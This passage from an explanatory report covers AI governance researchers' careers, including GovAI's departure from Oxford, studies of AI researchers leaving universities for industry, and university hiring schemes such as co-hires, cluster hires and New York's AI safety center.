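Sandberg says that GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI said in its announcement that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior role, and that Oxford would not let him hold both jobs. GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his dual appointment, so it had to change its leadership or leave. It had already been considering independence because it expected much less administration and more freedom to expand, and most of its members worked outside Oxford. The accounts are compatible, since the job offer may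 have determined when GovAI left and the bureaucracy may have made leaving attractive.

Oxford had a reasonable case for refusing, because if Dafoe had kept both jobs, an employee of an AI company would have led a university center that advised governments on regulating such companies. A reader of GovAI's announcement raised the same concern about the new nonprofit, which Dafoe was then planning to co-lead. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that no one sector, whether industry, government or academia, would have a majority on its board. By the time GovAI relaunched, Dafoe was its president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was running it as acting director.

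As a nonprofit, GovAI could advertise for research fellows and a chief of staff while the institute it had left was struggling to replace people. It planned a conference and student prizes, and considered making grants. Money was not a serious problem. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and nearly $800,000 from two other funders. Open Philanthropy, which gave about four-fifths of this, was also the institute's largest donor, so leaving the faculty had not made GovAI less dependent on one source of money.

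GovAI gave up Oxford's name and the services a university provides. At first it needed a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, to receive and manage money on its behalf as its fiscal sponsor. As a nonprofit, it also can't award doctorates or offer tenure, so a researcher who wants either has to go back to a university. But GovAI stayed in touch with its old colleagues. It kept its offices in the same Oxford building as the institute, and Garfinkel remained a research fellow there for a time.

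The move seems to have worked. GovAI still trains researchers through fellowships, and its former members have taken jobs in governments, AI companies and research organizations such as RAND. Robert Trager, who led one of its teams after the relaunch, now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so working at a nonprofit doesn't prevent a return to university work.

### Would a different home have helped?

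The Faculty of Philosophy did not object to every AI center or large donation. It also houses the Institute for Ethics in AI, which Oxford announced in 2019 after a gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. The institute opened in February 2021, during the freeze, according to the faculty's page *Institute for Ethics in AI*. It works with lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists, and its page *About the Institute* includes safety and governance in its mission. But it treats philosophy and the humanities as the foundation of this work, so philosophers can judge much of it by their own standards.

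Academic respectability may not be enough to keep a center open, however. In November 2024, Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional center, had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. Its researchers published widely in leading philosophy journals. But the institute closed in July 2025. Its closing statement gives no reason, so the cause could have been money, staff or something else unrelated to the faculty.

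The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School rather than the Faculty of Philosophy. Its partners in the engineering department can assess a proposal for checking data centers, which philosophers would have found difficult. A link with the School doesn't guarantee that a center will stay open, though, because the School also funded the Future of Humanity Institute at the start and supported it for years. The important difference is that the Faculty of Philosophy controlled the institute's appointments and grants.

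The Future of Humanity Institute's closure shows that a rich and influential center can fail if its department stops processing its contracts. It doesn't prove that the newer arrangement is better, because few centers combine rapid growth, unfamiliar subjects and a director who dislikes administration, as the institute did. The Initiative also hasn't faced a comparable strain yet, because its small technical program is much easier for a large engineering department to administer than 40 researchers on short contracts were for the philosophy faculty.

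## Why do researchers leave universities, and why do others stay?

GovAI left Oxford as a team, but researchers usually leave a university one at a time, and many go to companies. Two labor-market studies from 2026, covering AI researchers or computer scientists in general, measure who leaves, what they gain and how their work changes. Nobody appears to have counted departures from technical AI governance, so the studies are only indirect evidence about that field.

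### What leaving pays

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021 by matching their publications with Census Bureau job records, which come from the unemployment insurance system. These records also cover researchers who stopped publishing, whom earlier studies lost track of because they relied mostly on publications.

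The pay gap is widest at the top. In 2021, the top 1% of researchers in industry made at least $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 in academia. In 2001, the thresholds were $595,000 and $301,000. These figures are in 2015 dollars and leave out capital gains and unexercised stock options, so the best-paid company researchers make even more.

Few people in technical AI governance will get such an offer, so average salaries are a better guide for most of them. Between 2011 and 2021, men who did AI research averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. These figures probably exaggerate what a professor would gain by leaving, because doctoral students and part-time teachers lower the academic average.

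The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. At the higher rate, 19% of a group would leave over a six-year tenure track, compared with 12% at the lower rate. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate reached 6.6% in 2021. At that rate, a third would leave within six years.

These rates are a poor forecast for a center's own staff. A doctoral student who graduates and joins Google counts as leaving academia, although most students have to leave their university anyway. "Industry" also covers every employer outside higher education, so a researcher who left Stanford for RAND would count even if they kept studying the same governance problems. About 70% of those who left were still in industry within five years, and some of the others presumably returned to universities.

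Leaving a university changes what researchers produce as well as what they earn. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who went to industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Comparing them with people who stayed would be misleading, because anyone who changes jobs loses time to the move, and people who want to move may differ from people who don't. The study covers moves made between 2004 and 2018, and the three years before and after each one.

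Researchers who moved to industry and those who moved to another university had similar trends in output before the move. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the university movers and obtaining more than six times as many patents. They also earned 63% more.

The comparison can't show why the papers stopped. A company may restrict publication, or a researcher tired of writing papers may choose a job that doesn't require any.

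The data end in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and offers have grown since. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that new PhDs in AI-related fields could command high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries in 2025. Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was competing with Google for one promising researcher. In an extreme case, Meta reportedly offered one person $250 million over four years (*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Schneier on Security).

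### The papers that earn tenure also attract offers

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied how a successful paper affects a researcher's next job. They used data from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that makes rejected submissions and referees' scores public. Their data include about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper there between 2017 and 2020.

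Accepted authors differ from rejected ones in many ways, so the researchers gave more weight to rejected authors whose scores, backgrounds and job histories were similar to those of accepted authors. The comparison works because decisions on borderline papers involve a lot of luck. NeurIPS, another leading conference, judged some papers twice in 2014, and the second time it rejected 60% of the papers it had accepted the first time.

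Having a first submission to ICLR accepted rather than rejected raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at about 9 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for established academics.

Computer science departments award tenure largely for papers at conferences like these. Company recruiters therefore look for the same publication record as tenure committees, and they can make an offer years before the committee votes.

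The effect differed between men and women. After an acceptance, female students and postdocs were about 7 percentage points more likely to be in a tenure-track job one to two years later, with no lasting increase in jobs at top firms. Male students and postdocs went to those firms instead. The sample included only 728 female students and postdocs, and the study doesn't show whether universities were trying harder to hire women or companies were trying less hard.

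The "top firms" are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. The list omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since become two of the strongest competitors for AI researchers, so the study probably understates industry's pull. Its longer-term figures show the same shift toward industry. Among people who finished doctorates in 2005 and had published in computer science, 26% were on the tenure track three years later and 5% were at a top firm. Among the 2020 graduates, 15% were on the tenure track after three years and 11% were at a top firm.

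Miserocchi and colleagues also found that publishing fell, using different data and a different comparison group. Five years after the move, researchers at top firms were publishing 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. By a rough calculation, this means about 1,050 fewer AI papers and almost 2,000 fewer papers in other areas of computer science each year. The fall was steeper outside AI (65%) than in it (46%). Those other areas include security and computer architecture, which engineers need for checking data centers, so these moves could reduce verification research more than AI research.

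The studies differ on the quality of researchers' work after they move to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined top firms became more likely to publish highly cited AI papers, but less likely to publish anything that others cited. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. Neither study examined whether companies publish results that make their own products look unsafe, which may matter more to a regulator.

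### The departures of 2026

The Information reported in July 2026 that professors were leaving universities faster than before. A summary in Chinese by 张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, names several. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta that month, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who advised California on frontier AI, joined Meta in June.

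Some of these departures affect technical AI governance directly. Koyejo coauthored the paper that defines the field. He also worked with Li and Song on DecodingTrust, a 2023 set of tests for toxic output, privacy leaks and other faults in OpenAI's GPT models. All three have now joined one of OpenAI's competitors, so a government that asked them to repeat the tests would no longer get an independent opinion.

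Companies have also begun to recruit people who study AI's effects on society. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post article, describes three economists who changed employers within about three months. Alexander Imas of Chicago went to Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia went to Anthropic. Minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman, whom Coefficient Giving has backed to lead a new institute, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

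Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing professors to AI companies. Two of the school's professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, a figure repeated in 爱范儿's Chinese article *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

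Eighty is few compared with the thousands of people who teach computer science. Newspapers also report on famous professors who leave, but rarely on those who turn down an offer. None of the leaders of the centers at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Harvard is on these lists. But losing even a few people can hurt a small field. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization that studies AI and work, told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench of experts" who understand the technology and have the public's trust.

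### Compute, unreleased models and speed

Many researchers who leave want better equipment as much as better pay. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined DeepMind because research on the safety of frontier models required data, compute and a budget that she could get there. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 chips.

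Public money is slowly narrowing the gap. New York's universities share a $500 million computing consortium, Empire AI, which broke ground on a permanent building in November 2026. The building will house the consortium's third phase and should be operating by late summer 2028, according to University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026). A researcher who started a two-year postdoc in autumn 2026 would leave at about the time it opened.

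Companies can also offer access to models that nobody outside has seen. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who both decided against working for an AI company, write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers have models months ahead of the public ones. The median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days' work from AI agents for each day of human labor. Academics can use agents too, but only older ones, and they have to find the money to run them.

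Speed also matters in governance because a company may replace a model before a paper testing it is published. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. University researchers can post results online immediately, and most in machine learning do, but tenure committees will still want the conference version.

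David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. But some company employees say they have little more access than academics do. A governance researcher with an offer from a company could reasonably ask which models they would be allowed to test, how much compute they would get and who would decide.

### Does access matter equally for all governance work?

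It probably matters most for evaluating models and least for legal analysis. The ratings in this table are judgments based on what the work requires, since nobody has measured them.

| Work | What a university can usually provide | What a frontier lab can add | Pull of the lab's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Paid use of public models and full access to open-weight ones | Unreleased models, internal tools and much more compute | Strong |
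| Hardware verification | Chips, power meters and somewhere to test them | Full-size data centers and experience of real training runs | Moderate |
| Legal analysis | Laws, court decisions and companies' published policies | Internal procedures, usually confidential | Weak |

To judge whether a model is safe to release, an evaluator has to test it before release, and only the company can allow that. But much useful evaluation, including Stephen Casper's research on open-weight models, doesn't require a company's permission. Outsiders can also compare several companies' models, as Stanford's transparency index compares the companies' disclosures, while a company's employees will mostly test its own models.

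Hardware verification depends less on secret models, and Oxford's engineering department already has machines suitable for experiments. It is harder to know how close to full speed chips run in real training, which the inspector in the earlier example had to estimate. An engineer would learn what to expect by working at a frontier lab, but a confidentiality agreement might then prevent them from telling the inspector.

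Lawyers can do most of their work with public documents. They would learn more about whether a company follows its own safety policy by working there, but they probably couldn't publish it. Access to a company is only useful to a regulator if the people who have it are free to report what they find.

Publishing records loosely fit this ranking. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, before they moved, people who joined top firms were publishing almost twice as much in core AI areas as people who joined the tenure track. In a set of fields that includes security and human-computer interaction, the two groups' output had grown in broadly similar ways. Doctoral graduates with papers in other parts of computer science were more likely to stay in academia, while those with AI papers were less likely to enter the tenure track. A center may therefore find it harder to keep its model evaluators than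 its hardware specialists. The study didn't cover lawyers or governance research as such.

Access can't be the whole explanation, because companies are also hiring economists and philosophers, who don't need 100,000 chips. Some of them want data on how people use AI, but that data may be less valuable than it sounds. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace that worker. A government that wants to predict job losses would also need information from employers.

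### Independence

Researchers who stay at universities can usually publish what they find, while those at companies may need someone else's approval. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. Most of the reviewers' comments concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The employee thought this influenced which projects people chose, because few wanted to spend months on something they couldn't release.

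Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, and the OpenAI employee was anonymous, so it's hard to check either account. Still, Carson chairs a political group that Anthropic supports, so he is unlikely to invent complaints about the industry. Defenders of the companies point out that the companies publish some unwelcome results. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, says that it produces data for the world even when the findings about AI are negative.

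University researchers face pressure too, since donors influence which subjects they study. But donors don't normally review each paper and decide whether it can be published.

The prospect of a company job can affect people who never take one. Casper told Tiku that most of the people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic one day, and that this could narrow the research they did and the policies they recommended. In May 2026 Casper publicly promised never to work for a big technology company. He was responding to a friend on Capitol Hill who said that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some connection to industry. If the friend is right, researchers who stay independent of the companies that governments want to regulate may lose influence with those governments.

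Frazier and Chandar worry more about society as a whole. They think expertise is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that if professors and students keep leaving universities, too few people outside AI companies will know enough to govern what those companies build. Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, the founding dean of a computing and AI college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, similarly describes universities as a "counterbalance" to industry in WisBusiness' *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry* (2026).

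Students are another reason to stay. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at the Kempner Institute, told Transformer that AI safety is extremely popular and that academia has no shortage of students for it. A professor may do more for the field by training ten people in auditing than by performing ten audits. Universities also benefit from the public's trust in scientists. A large majority of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were confident scientists act in the public interest, though that confidence may not extend to AI researchers.

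The best argument for joining a company is that insiders can fix problems before they reach the public. One evaluator who persuades a company to delay a dangerous model might prevent more harm than several outsiders who discover the danger after its release. But this depends on whether the company listens. Eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told New York Magazine why they left. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, employees complained that leaders listened carefully and promised changes they didn't make. Everyone interviewed had quit, so the article can't show how often people inside succeed.

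Some researchers who left AI companies had joined because they knew AI was dangerous, and later lost confidence in the companies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, afraid of the models coming next. Others thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Those who leave may not be free to discuss everything they saw, because a company can make them sign an agreement not to criticize it if they want to keep shares they have already earned. A center that hires a former company researcher to audit AI systems would need to find out whether the researcher has signed such an agreement.

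### Leave and second jobs

Professors can sometimes work at a company without giving up their university post. They can take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, visit the company as a researcher, or work there part-time. News reports often describe all of these as leaving. Jelani Nelson, for example, stepped down as chair of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley and joined Anthropic, but koutian.is-a.dev's *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* points out that Nelson was going on leave and had not resigned as a professor. Jones, Imas, Korinek and Tsimerman are also on leave.

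This arrangement can help both sides. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, describes a cycle in which academics go into industry, learn how it works and bring that knowledge back to their students. A governance center would benefit more than most, because its researchers write rules for companies that few of them have worked at. But Gonzalez expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He told The Information that someone used to a company's resources would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

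According to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026), the philosopher Ben Levinstein went to Anthropic while on leave from his post as an associate professor at Illinois, then decided to leave the university and stay at the company. The figure of 70% still in industry within five years is weak support for Gonzalez's prediction because it includes students and postdocs, who had no job to go back to. Tenured professors on leave would give up much more by staying in industry.

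While a professor is on leave, the university usually can't give the post to anyone else, and someone still has to supervise the students and take responsibility for any grants. When Koyejo joined Meta, it was unclear whether he would keep teaching at Stanford, where one of his doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. If a center has only one or two professors who can hold grants, a year's leave by one of them could prevent it from applying for its next grant.

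Second jobs have become somewhat more common too. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. Second jobs in industry provided 7.6% of academics' earnings, up from 6.3%. The true figures are higher, because the records leave out most consulting.

Both arrangements create conflicts of interest. In July 2026 Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while on leave at Anthropic, which said he was serving as an independent expert. He is advising the central bank about a technology his employer sells, though he may well give the same advice as before. Oxford avoided a similar problem by refusing to let Allan Dafoe run GovAI while working for DeepMind, but it lost GovAI as a result.

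Some public roles rule out such a combination. The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers, so the Cambridge researchers who sit on it would presumably have to resign from the panel before taking leave to work for one. The conflict can also continue after a researcher returns to the university, because a professor who still holds shares in an AI company could lose money if a strict new rule lowers their value. The professor can disclose the shares, sell them or stay out of decisions that affect the company, but staying out could exclude the person who knows most about it.

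Universities mainly grant leave to researchers with permanent posts. A tenured professor can try a company for a year and come back if it disappoints. A postdoc whose contract ends in eighteen months would have to give up the university job to accept the same offer, with no guarantee of being able to return.

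## What have universities tried in order to hire and keep hybrid researchers?

Universities can rarely match what AI companies pay, so they compete by offering secure posts, better equipment or more time for research. Most of their recent schemes are for AI in general, and many have only been announced so far.

### Co-hires

A co-hire is a professor who is based in a department but draws part of their salary from a university-wide institute. In October 2026, Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences (ICDS) announced 26 co-hires. They join more than 30 existing co-hires, and each will belong to both ICDS and a home department or campus (McIlwain, 2026, *ICDS announces 26 co-hires in support of AI initiatives*).

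The Huck Institutes, also at Penn State, have more than 100 co-hires in the life sciences. Under their written rules, they pay up to half of a professor's salary and never more than the home department pays. They commit to this for five years, then review the professor's research, interdisciplinary work and participation in Huck activities. If Huck doesn't renew its share, the department has to take it over. After the tenth year, Huck reduces its contribution by a fifth each year, even for a successful co-hire. ICDS has its own *Policies* on reviewing co-hires, so its terms may differ.

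Suppose a professor earns $150,000 and Huck pays half. After ten years, the department's share would start rising from $75,000 by $15,000 a year until it covered the whole salary. The professor's pay would stay the same throughout. A postdoc usually loses the job when a grant ends, but a co-hire with tenure keeps it because the department has committed to taking over Huck's share. Research fellows at Penn State ICDS have no such backing, and their appointments last one year with a possible second.

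The home department will eventually pay for the whole post, so it has a strong reason to choose someone it would have wanted anyway. To counter this, Huck puts a member of its executive board on the search committee and can withdraw if the department prefers a candidate who would probably serve only the department's needs. But the department still decides whether to recommend tenure, and Huck has no vote, so a co-hire who studies data-center verification would have to satisfy computer scientists or political scientists.

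The timing of Huck's reviews could also cause trouble. Huck reviews co-hires after their fifth year, and American universities usually decide tenure in the sixth. If Huck rates a co-hire only "fair," it discusses that person with the dean and the department head, who would hear about the rating shortly before the tenure decision.

*Interdisciplinary Hiring, Tenure and Promotion*, a 2023 guide for universities, recommends basing any interdisciplinary post on a written agreement. For joint appointments, it advises assigning at least 60% of a professor's duties to one department, because an even split makes it harder to manage what each department expects.

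Huck doesn't require every co-hire to be an interdisciplinary researcher, as long as they look for collaborators in other disciplines. Co-hiring can therefore produce mixed teams of specialists as easily as it can produce hybrid researchers.

It is unclear how many of the 26 new ICDS professors will work on AI governance. Some have an interest in policy, and Penn State's Dickinson Law school is a partner in part of the program. Dana Calacci, an existing co-hire listed on ICDS's *Faculty Co-Hires* page, has worked with delivery workers to audit the algorithm that set their pay. The next hiring round covers AI and materials, AI and health, and the foundations of AI, so a governance researcher would probably have to apply under the last.

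The program has lasted ten years, which is a good sign. According to Penn State's *Institute sponsors four co-funded faculty positions in AI and data science*, it began in 2016 and had 33 faculty in 2021–22. The total was still just over 30 before the latest group arrived, but we can't tell from these totals how many of the original professors stayed or got tenure.

### Group hiring

In cluster hiring, a university recruits several professors, often in different departments, to work on one subject. The University of Wisconsin–Madison started the first large program in 1998. Cluster hiring might appeal to a governance researcher, because an engineer who joins a department alone may have no colleagues nearby who understand treaties.

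Rice University announced 75 AI faculty posts in October 2026. According to Blumberg's *Ambition in Action*, an article in Rice's magazine, 30 of these professors have already joined, across nearly every school, and Rice plans to hire the other 45 over the next five years. Ohio State University plans to hire 100 tenure-track professors within five years (*Ohio State to hire 100 new faculty with AI expertise*, 2025), and WashU, in St. Louis, plans to hire more than 30 within three years. None of the three universities has set a public target for governance hires.

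Departments often control which specialists a cluster gets. In WashU's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire*, departments had until October 15, 2026, to propose posts, and an advisory council to the dean would review the proposals. A hybrid researcher could apply only if a department had proposed a suitable post.

The University of Maryland has hired a group with more obvious relevance to governance. In February 2026 the University of Maryland named five professors as the first core faculty of its AI institute, including these three:

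- Swati Srivastava, a political scientist who studies the power of private companies in global governance, in the department of government and politics;
- Ritwik Gupta, a computer scientist who works on computer vision and national security and has also written about export controls on AI chips, in computer science;
- Ilaria Canavotto, who works on logic, AI and law, in philosophy.

The other two specialize in health. Canavotto had been a postdoc at Maryland since 2021, so the university used the cluster to keep an interdisciplinary researcher as well as to recruit new ones. Srivastava, Gupta and Canavotto could together study how to verify an agreement on AI chips, but each must satisfy a separate department and they don't have to work together.

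Professors hired in earlier clusters often didn't work together. For *Interdisciplinary Cluster Hiring Initiatives in U.S. Research Universities*, Bloom, Curran and Brint surveyed 509 professors hired through clusters and got 199 usable replies from 20 universities. About 60% said their group had no agreed research agenda, and 23% never collaborated with other members. One explained that the group was spread across departments and that "each faculty had to follow each department's tenure rule." Even so, 56% said joining the cluster had improved their career.

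Members were more satisfied in groups that had a common agenda and someone who could translate between disciplines. Only 42% said their group had such a person. This supports including a hybrid researcher in a cluster of specialists, though the survey doesn't establish that translators caused the satisfaction. Satisfied members may be more likely to describe a colleague as a translator.

Bloom and colleagues also studied ten groups closely and found only one that was fairly cohesive. It worked on big data at a public university in the East that planned its clusters unusually carefully. Times Higher Education's *US 'cluster hiring' failing to meet promise, says study* (2020) reports that Brint later identified Penn State as the university with the best approach. Eyrich's *How cluster hiring at U.S. research universities has fared* (2020) describes how Penn State sometimes identified candidates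 years in advance and created clusters only where it was already strong. It also gave new groups seed money for joint projects. Another university could quickly copy the seed money and written agreements, but not the existing strength.

Less is known about what happened to the people hired. Bloom and colleagues cite research at Stanford that found some evidence that professors hired explicitly into interdisciplinary teams received tenure at lower rates. It also found that others on such teams were more likely to leave the university. Bloom and colleagues' own survey may look too favorable, since people who had already left were probably harder to reach.

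Departments typically keep control of tenure for cluster hires, so a provost's support for interdisciplinary work may not help a candidate much in the department's tenure vote. Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland (2025), in *Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order*, used 59 interviews at a prestigious private university to study how department members maintain disciplinary tenure norms.

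Universities' reviews of their own spending on cluster hiring are more positive. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cluster Program* summarizes a 2008 review of the program, which found it successful. It had created or strengthened 49 interdisciplinary areas whose faculty matched those in ordinary departments in teaching, research and outreach. Syracuse University's *Update on Cluster Hire Initiative* (2023) reports that clusters brought in excellent faculty but that the university needed to do more to maximize their impact.

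Clusters are also vulnerable to budget cuts and changes of leadership. Wisconsin suspended its program after four rounds because of budget constraints (The Badger Herald, *University launches cluster hiring initiative to recruit new faculty*, 2017), then revived it. Wisconsin has since stopped accepting new proposals and now directs people to a different program. At another university in Bloom and colleagues' study, a third round was about to start when the financial crisis forced the university to return $120 million to the state. A tenure-track professor hired in the first round would normally keep the job if the program were cut, but the university might never hire the colleagues who were supposed to follow.

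### New York's statewide center

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research lets researchers join without changing jobs. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in November 2026 at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). More than 80 researchers will stay at their home institutions and use Empire AI's computers, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research Center* (2026). Jeannette Wing of Columbia and Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech are the interim co-directors.

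Much of the planned work is technical AI governance. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says the mission includes basic scientific research and independent testing of frontier models. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Reuel and colleagues would call this kind of work "assessment".

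New York also opened a website where large AI companies can register under the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety and reporting. The center's tests could help officials judge whether the companies' reports are believable. But reporting requirements alone wouldn't let a professor test a model before its release, the access many evaluators most want.

The state describes the 80 researchers as experts in AI safety, security and computer science. It doesn't mention law or public policy, although some of them may know both. Without people who understand those fields, the center might produce excellent test results that officials struggle to turn into rules.

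New York has emphasized bringing together people who already have jobs, and it is unclear how many posts the center will add. Thomas Secunda, a Bloomberg cofounder who chairs Empire AI, gave the center $30 million, and SUNY promised a $25 million capital investment, according to Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper. Capital funds normally pay for buildings and equipment, so Secunda's gift would more likely pay for any new researchers. The center was still settling its priorities in November, when it held a conference to "sharpen focus," according to Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research*.

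Binghamton University's Harpur College plans to hire a cluster of faculty in "AI and Society" over several years, according to the university's *Cluster Hires*. It wants scholars of AI's ethics and risks as well as people who use AI to study society, so only some of the posts may suit a governance researcher.

The statewide center gives tenured professors at Columbia or Cornell computing power without requiring them to join a company or move to Binghamton. It doesn't automatically give them more time, because they still have to teach and supervise students at their own universities. An assistant professor's home department will decide whether testing a model for the state counts as research or service. A postdoc whose contract is running out gains nothing unless one of the center's members has money to hire.

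### Retraining social scientists

It can be easier to teach an existing professor about AI than to create a new post. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative planned to train 15 to 20 political scientists and other social scientists in its first Academic Upskilling Program. Its *Call for Applications* (2026) describes monthly online sessions on how AI works, how governments regulate it and what they are debating. Fellows need no technical background. They develop research proposals in small groups and get feedback at a conference in Oxford, scheduled for October 8–10.

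After the conference, fellows can compete for seed grants and course buyouts. A course buyout pays a university to hire someone else to teach a professor's class. The buyouts may be as valuable as the training, because a professor who has just learned about AI still needs time to study it.

The Initiative was especially interested in people who study subjects like international monitoring, industry regulation and crisis management. A scholar of arms inspections would know why a government might refuse to let foreigners install sensors in a data center. But they would probably still need an engineer to estimate how close to full speed the chips were running, since a few online sessions can't replace years of experience with machine learning. The program is likely to produce social scientists who can work well with engineers, but only a few of them will become hybrid researchers.

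Oxford's technical doctoral students, by contrast, start with technical subjects and learn policy through their supervisors and projects.

| | Upskilling program for social scientists | Technical doctorate with policy supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Monthly sessions and a three-day conference, then possible research support | Three to four years |
| Likely technical ability | Enough to ask good questions and read results critically | Enough to build and test tools |
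| Likely policy ability | Deep in the fellow's own specialty | Depends on the project and supervisor |
| Job afterwards | Many fellows should be able to keep the one they have | The graduate has to find one |
| Who judges the research | Usually a social science department | Engineers or computer scientists |

Retraining has an advantage in tenure cases. A political scientist who writes about monitoring AI agreements can publish in political science journals, and their department will know how to judge the work, whereas an engineer may get little credit for the same article. However, the fellows are at different career stages, so some may be on short contracts.

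The program was only announced in April 2026, so it is too early to know whether it works. Attendance and satisfaction would be weak evidence. It would be more useful to know how many fellows still publish on AI governance three years later, after the seed grants have run out, and whether engineers want to work with them again.

### Longer-lasting posts

A research-scientist track lets people build a career in research without becoming professors. MIT FutureTech's research scientists are probably the best example in this field, and Rishi Bommasani has a similar post at Stanford. These researchers don't have to win a department's vote for tenure, so they can write a policy report or build a database while worrying less about which discipline it belongs to.

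They still need someone to pay them, even at universities like MIT, where a contract can have no end date. Other universities offer less security. Penn State's College of Health and Human Development, for example, treats all non-tenure-track faculty posts as limited-term appointments.

Central funding can make these posts more secure. The provost's office at the University of Texas at Austin is helping to pay for new tenured, tenure-track and "professional-track" AI faculty, according to UT Austin's *'Year of AI' Faculty Recruitment Initiative Aims to Bring More World-Class Professors to UT*. The program covers AI and data analytics generally. It would help governance if a department used some of the money to hire someone such as an auditor of language models.

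Teaching can also fund longer contracts, because tuition comes in every year. Under the *Teaching Faculty Policies* of William & Mary's computing school, new teaching faculty on renewable appointments normally get a three-year contract, followed by contracts of three to five years depending on rank. A hybrid researcher in such a post could teach a course on AI auditing, but the teaching would leave less time for their own audits.

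A professor of practice usually comes from a career outside academia. The post would suit a former regulator or someone who has tested models at a company, because the university can judge them on that experience and ask for fewer academic papers. But it usually doesn't come with tenure, and none of the AI governance researchers discussed so far holds such a post. Harvard's Kennedy School instead put Stephen Casper on the tenure track, which offers more security if he earns tenure.

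Endowed chairs last longest because investment income helps pay for them. Hal Daumé, who directs Maryland's AI institute, holds one in computer science and has also led a federally funded institute on trustworthy AI in law and society. Universities usually give chairs to people who already have tenure, so a chair does more to keep a senior professor than to help a postdoc stay. Keeping the professor can also protect the jobs of junior staff paid from that professor's grant.

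Paying a professor's whole salary this way would take an endowment of $6.5 million, assuming the post costs $260,000 a year including benefits and the university spends 4% of the endowment annually. If Binghamton put all of Secunda's $30 million into an endowment, it could support four such professors. Many chairs cost less because they only add to a salary the university already pays, so they don't create a new post.

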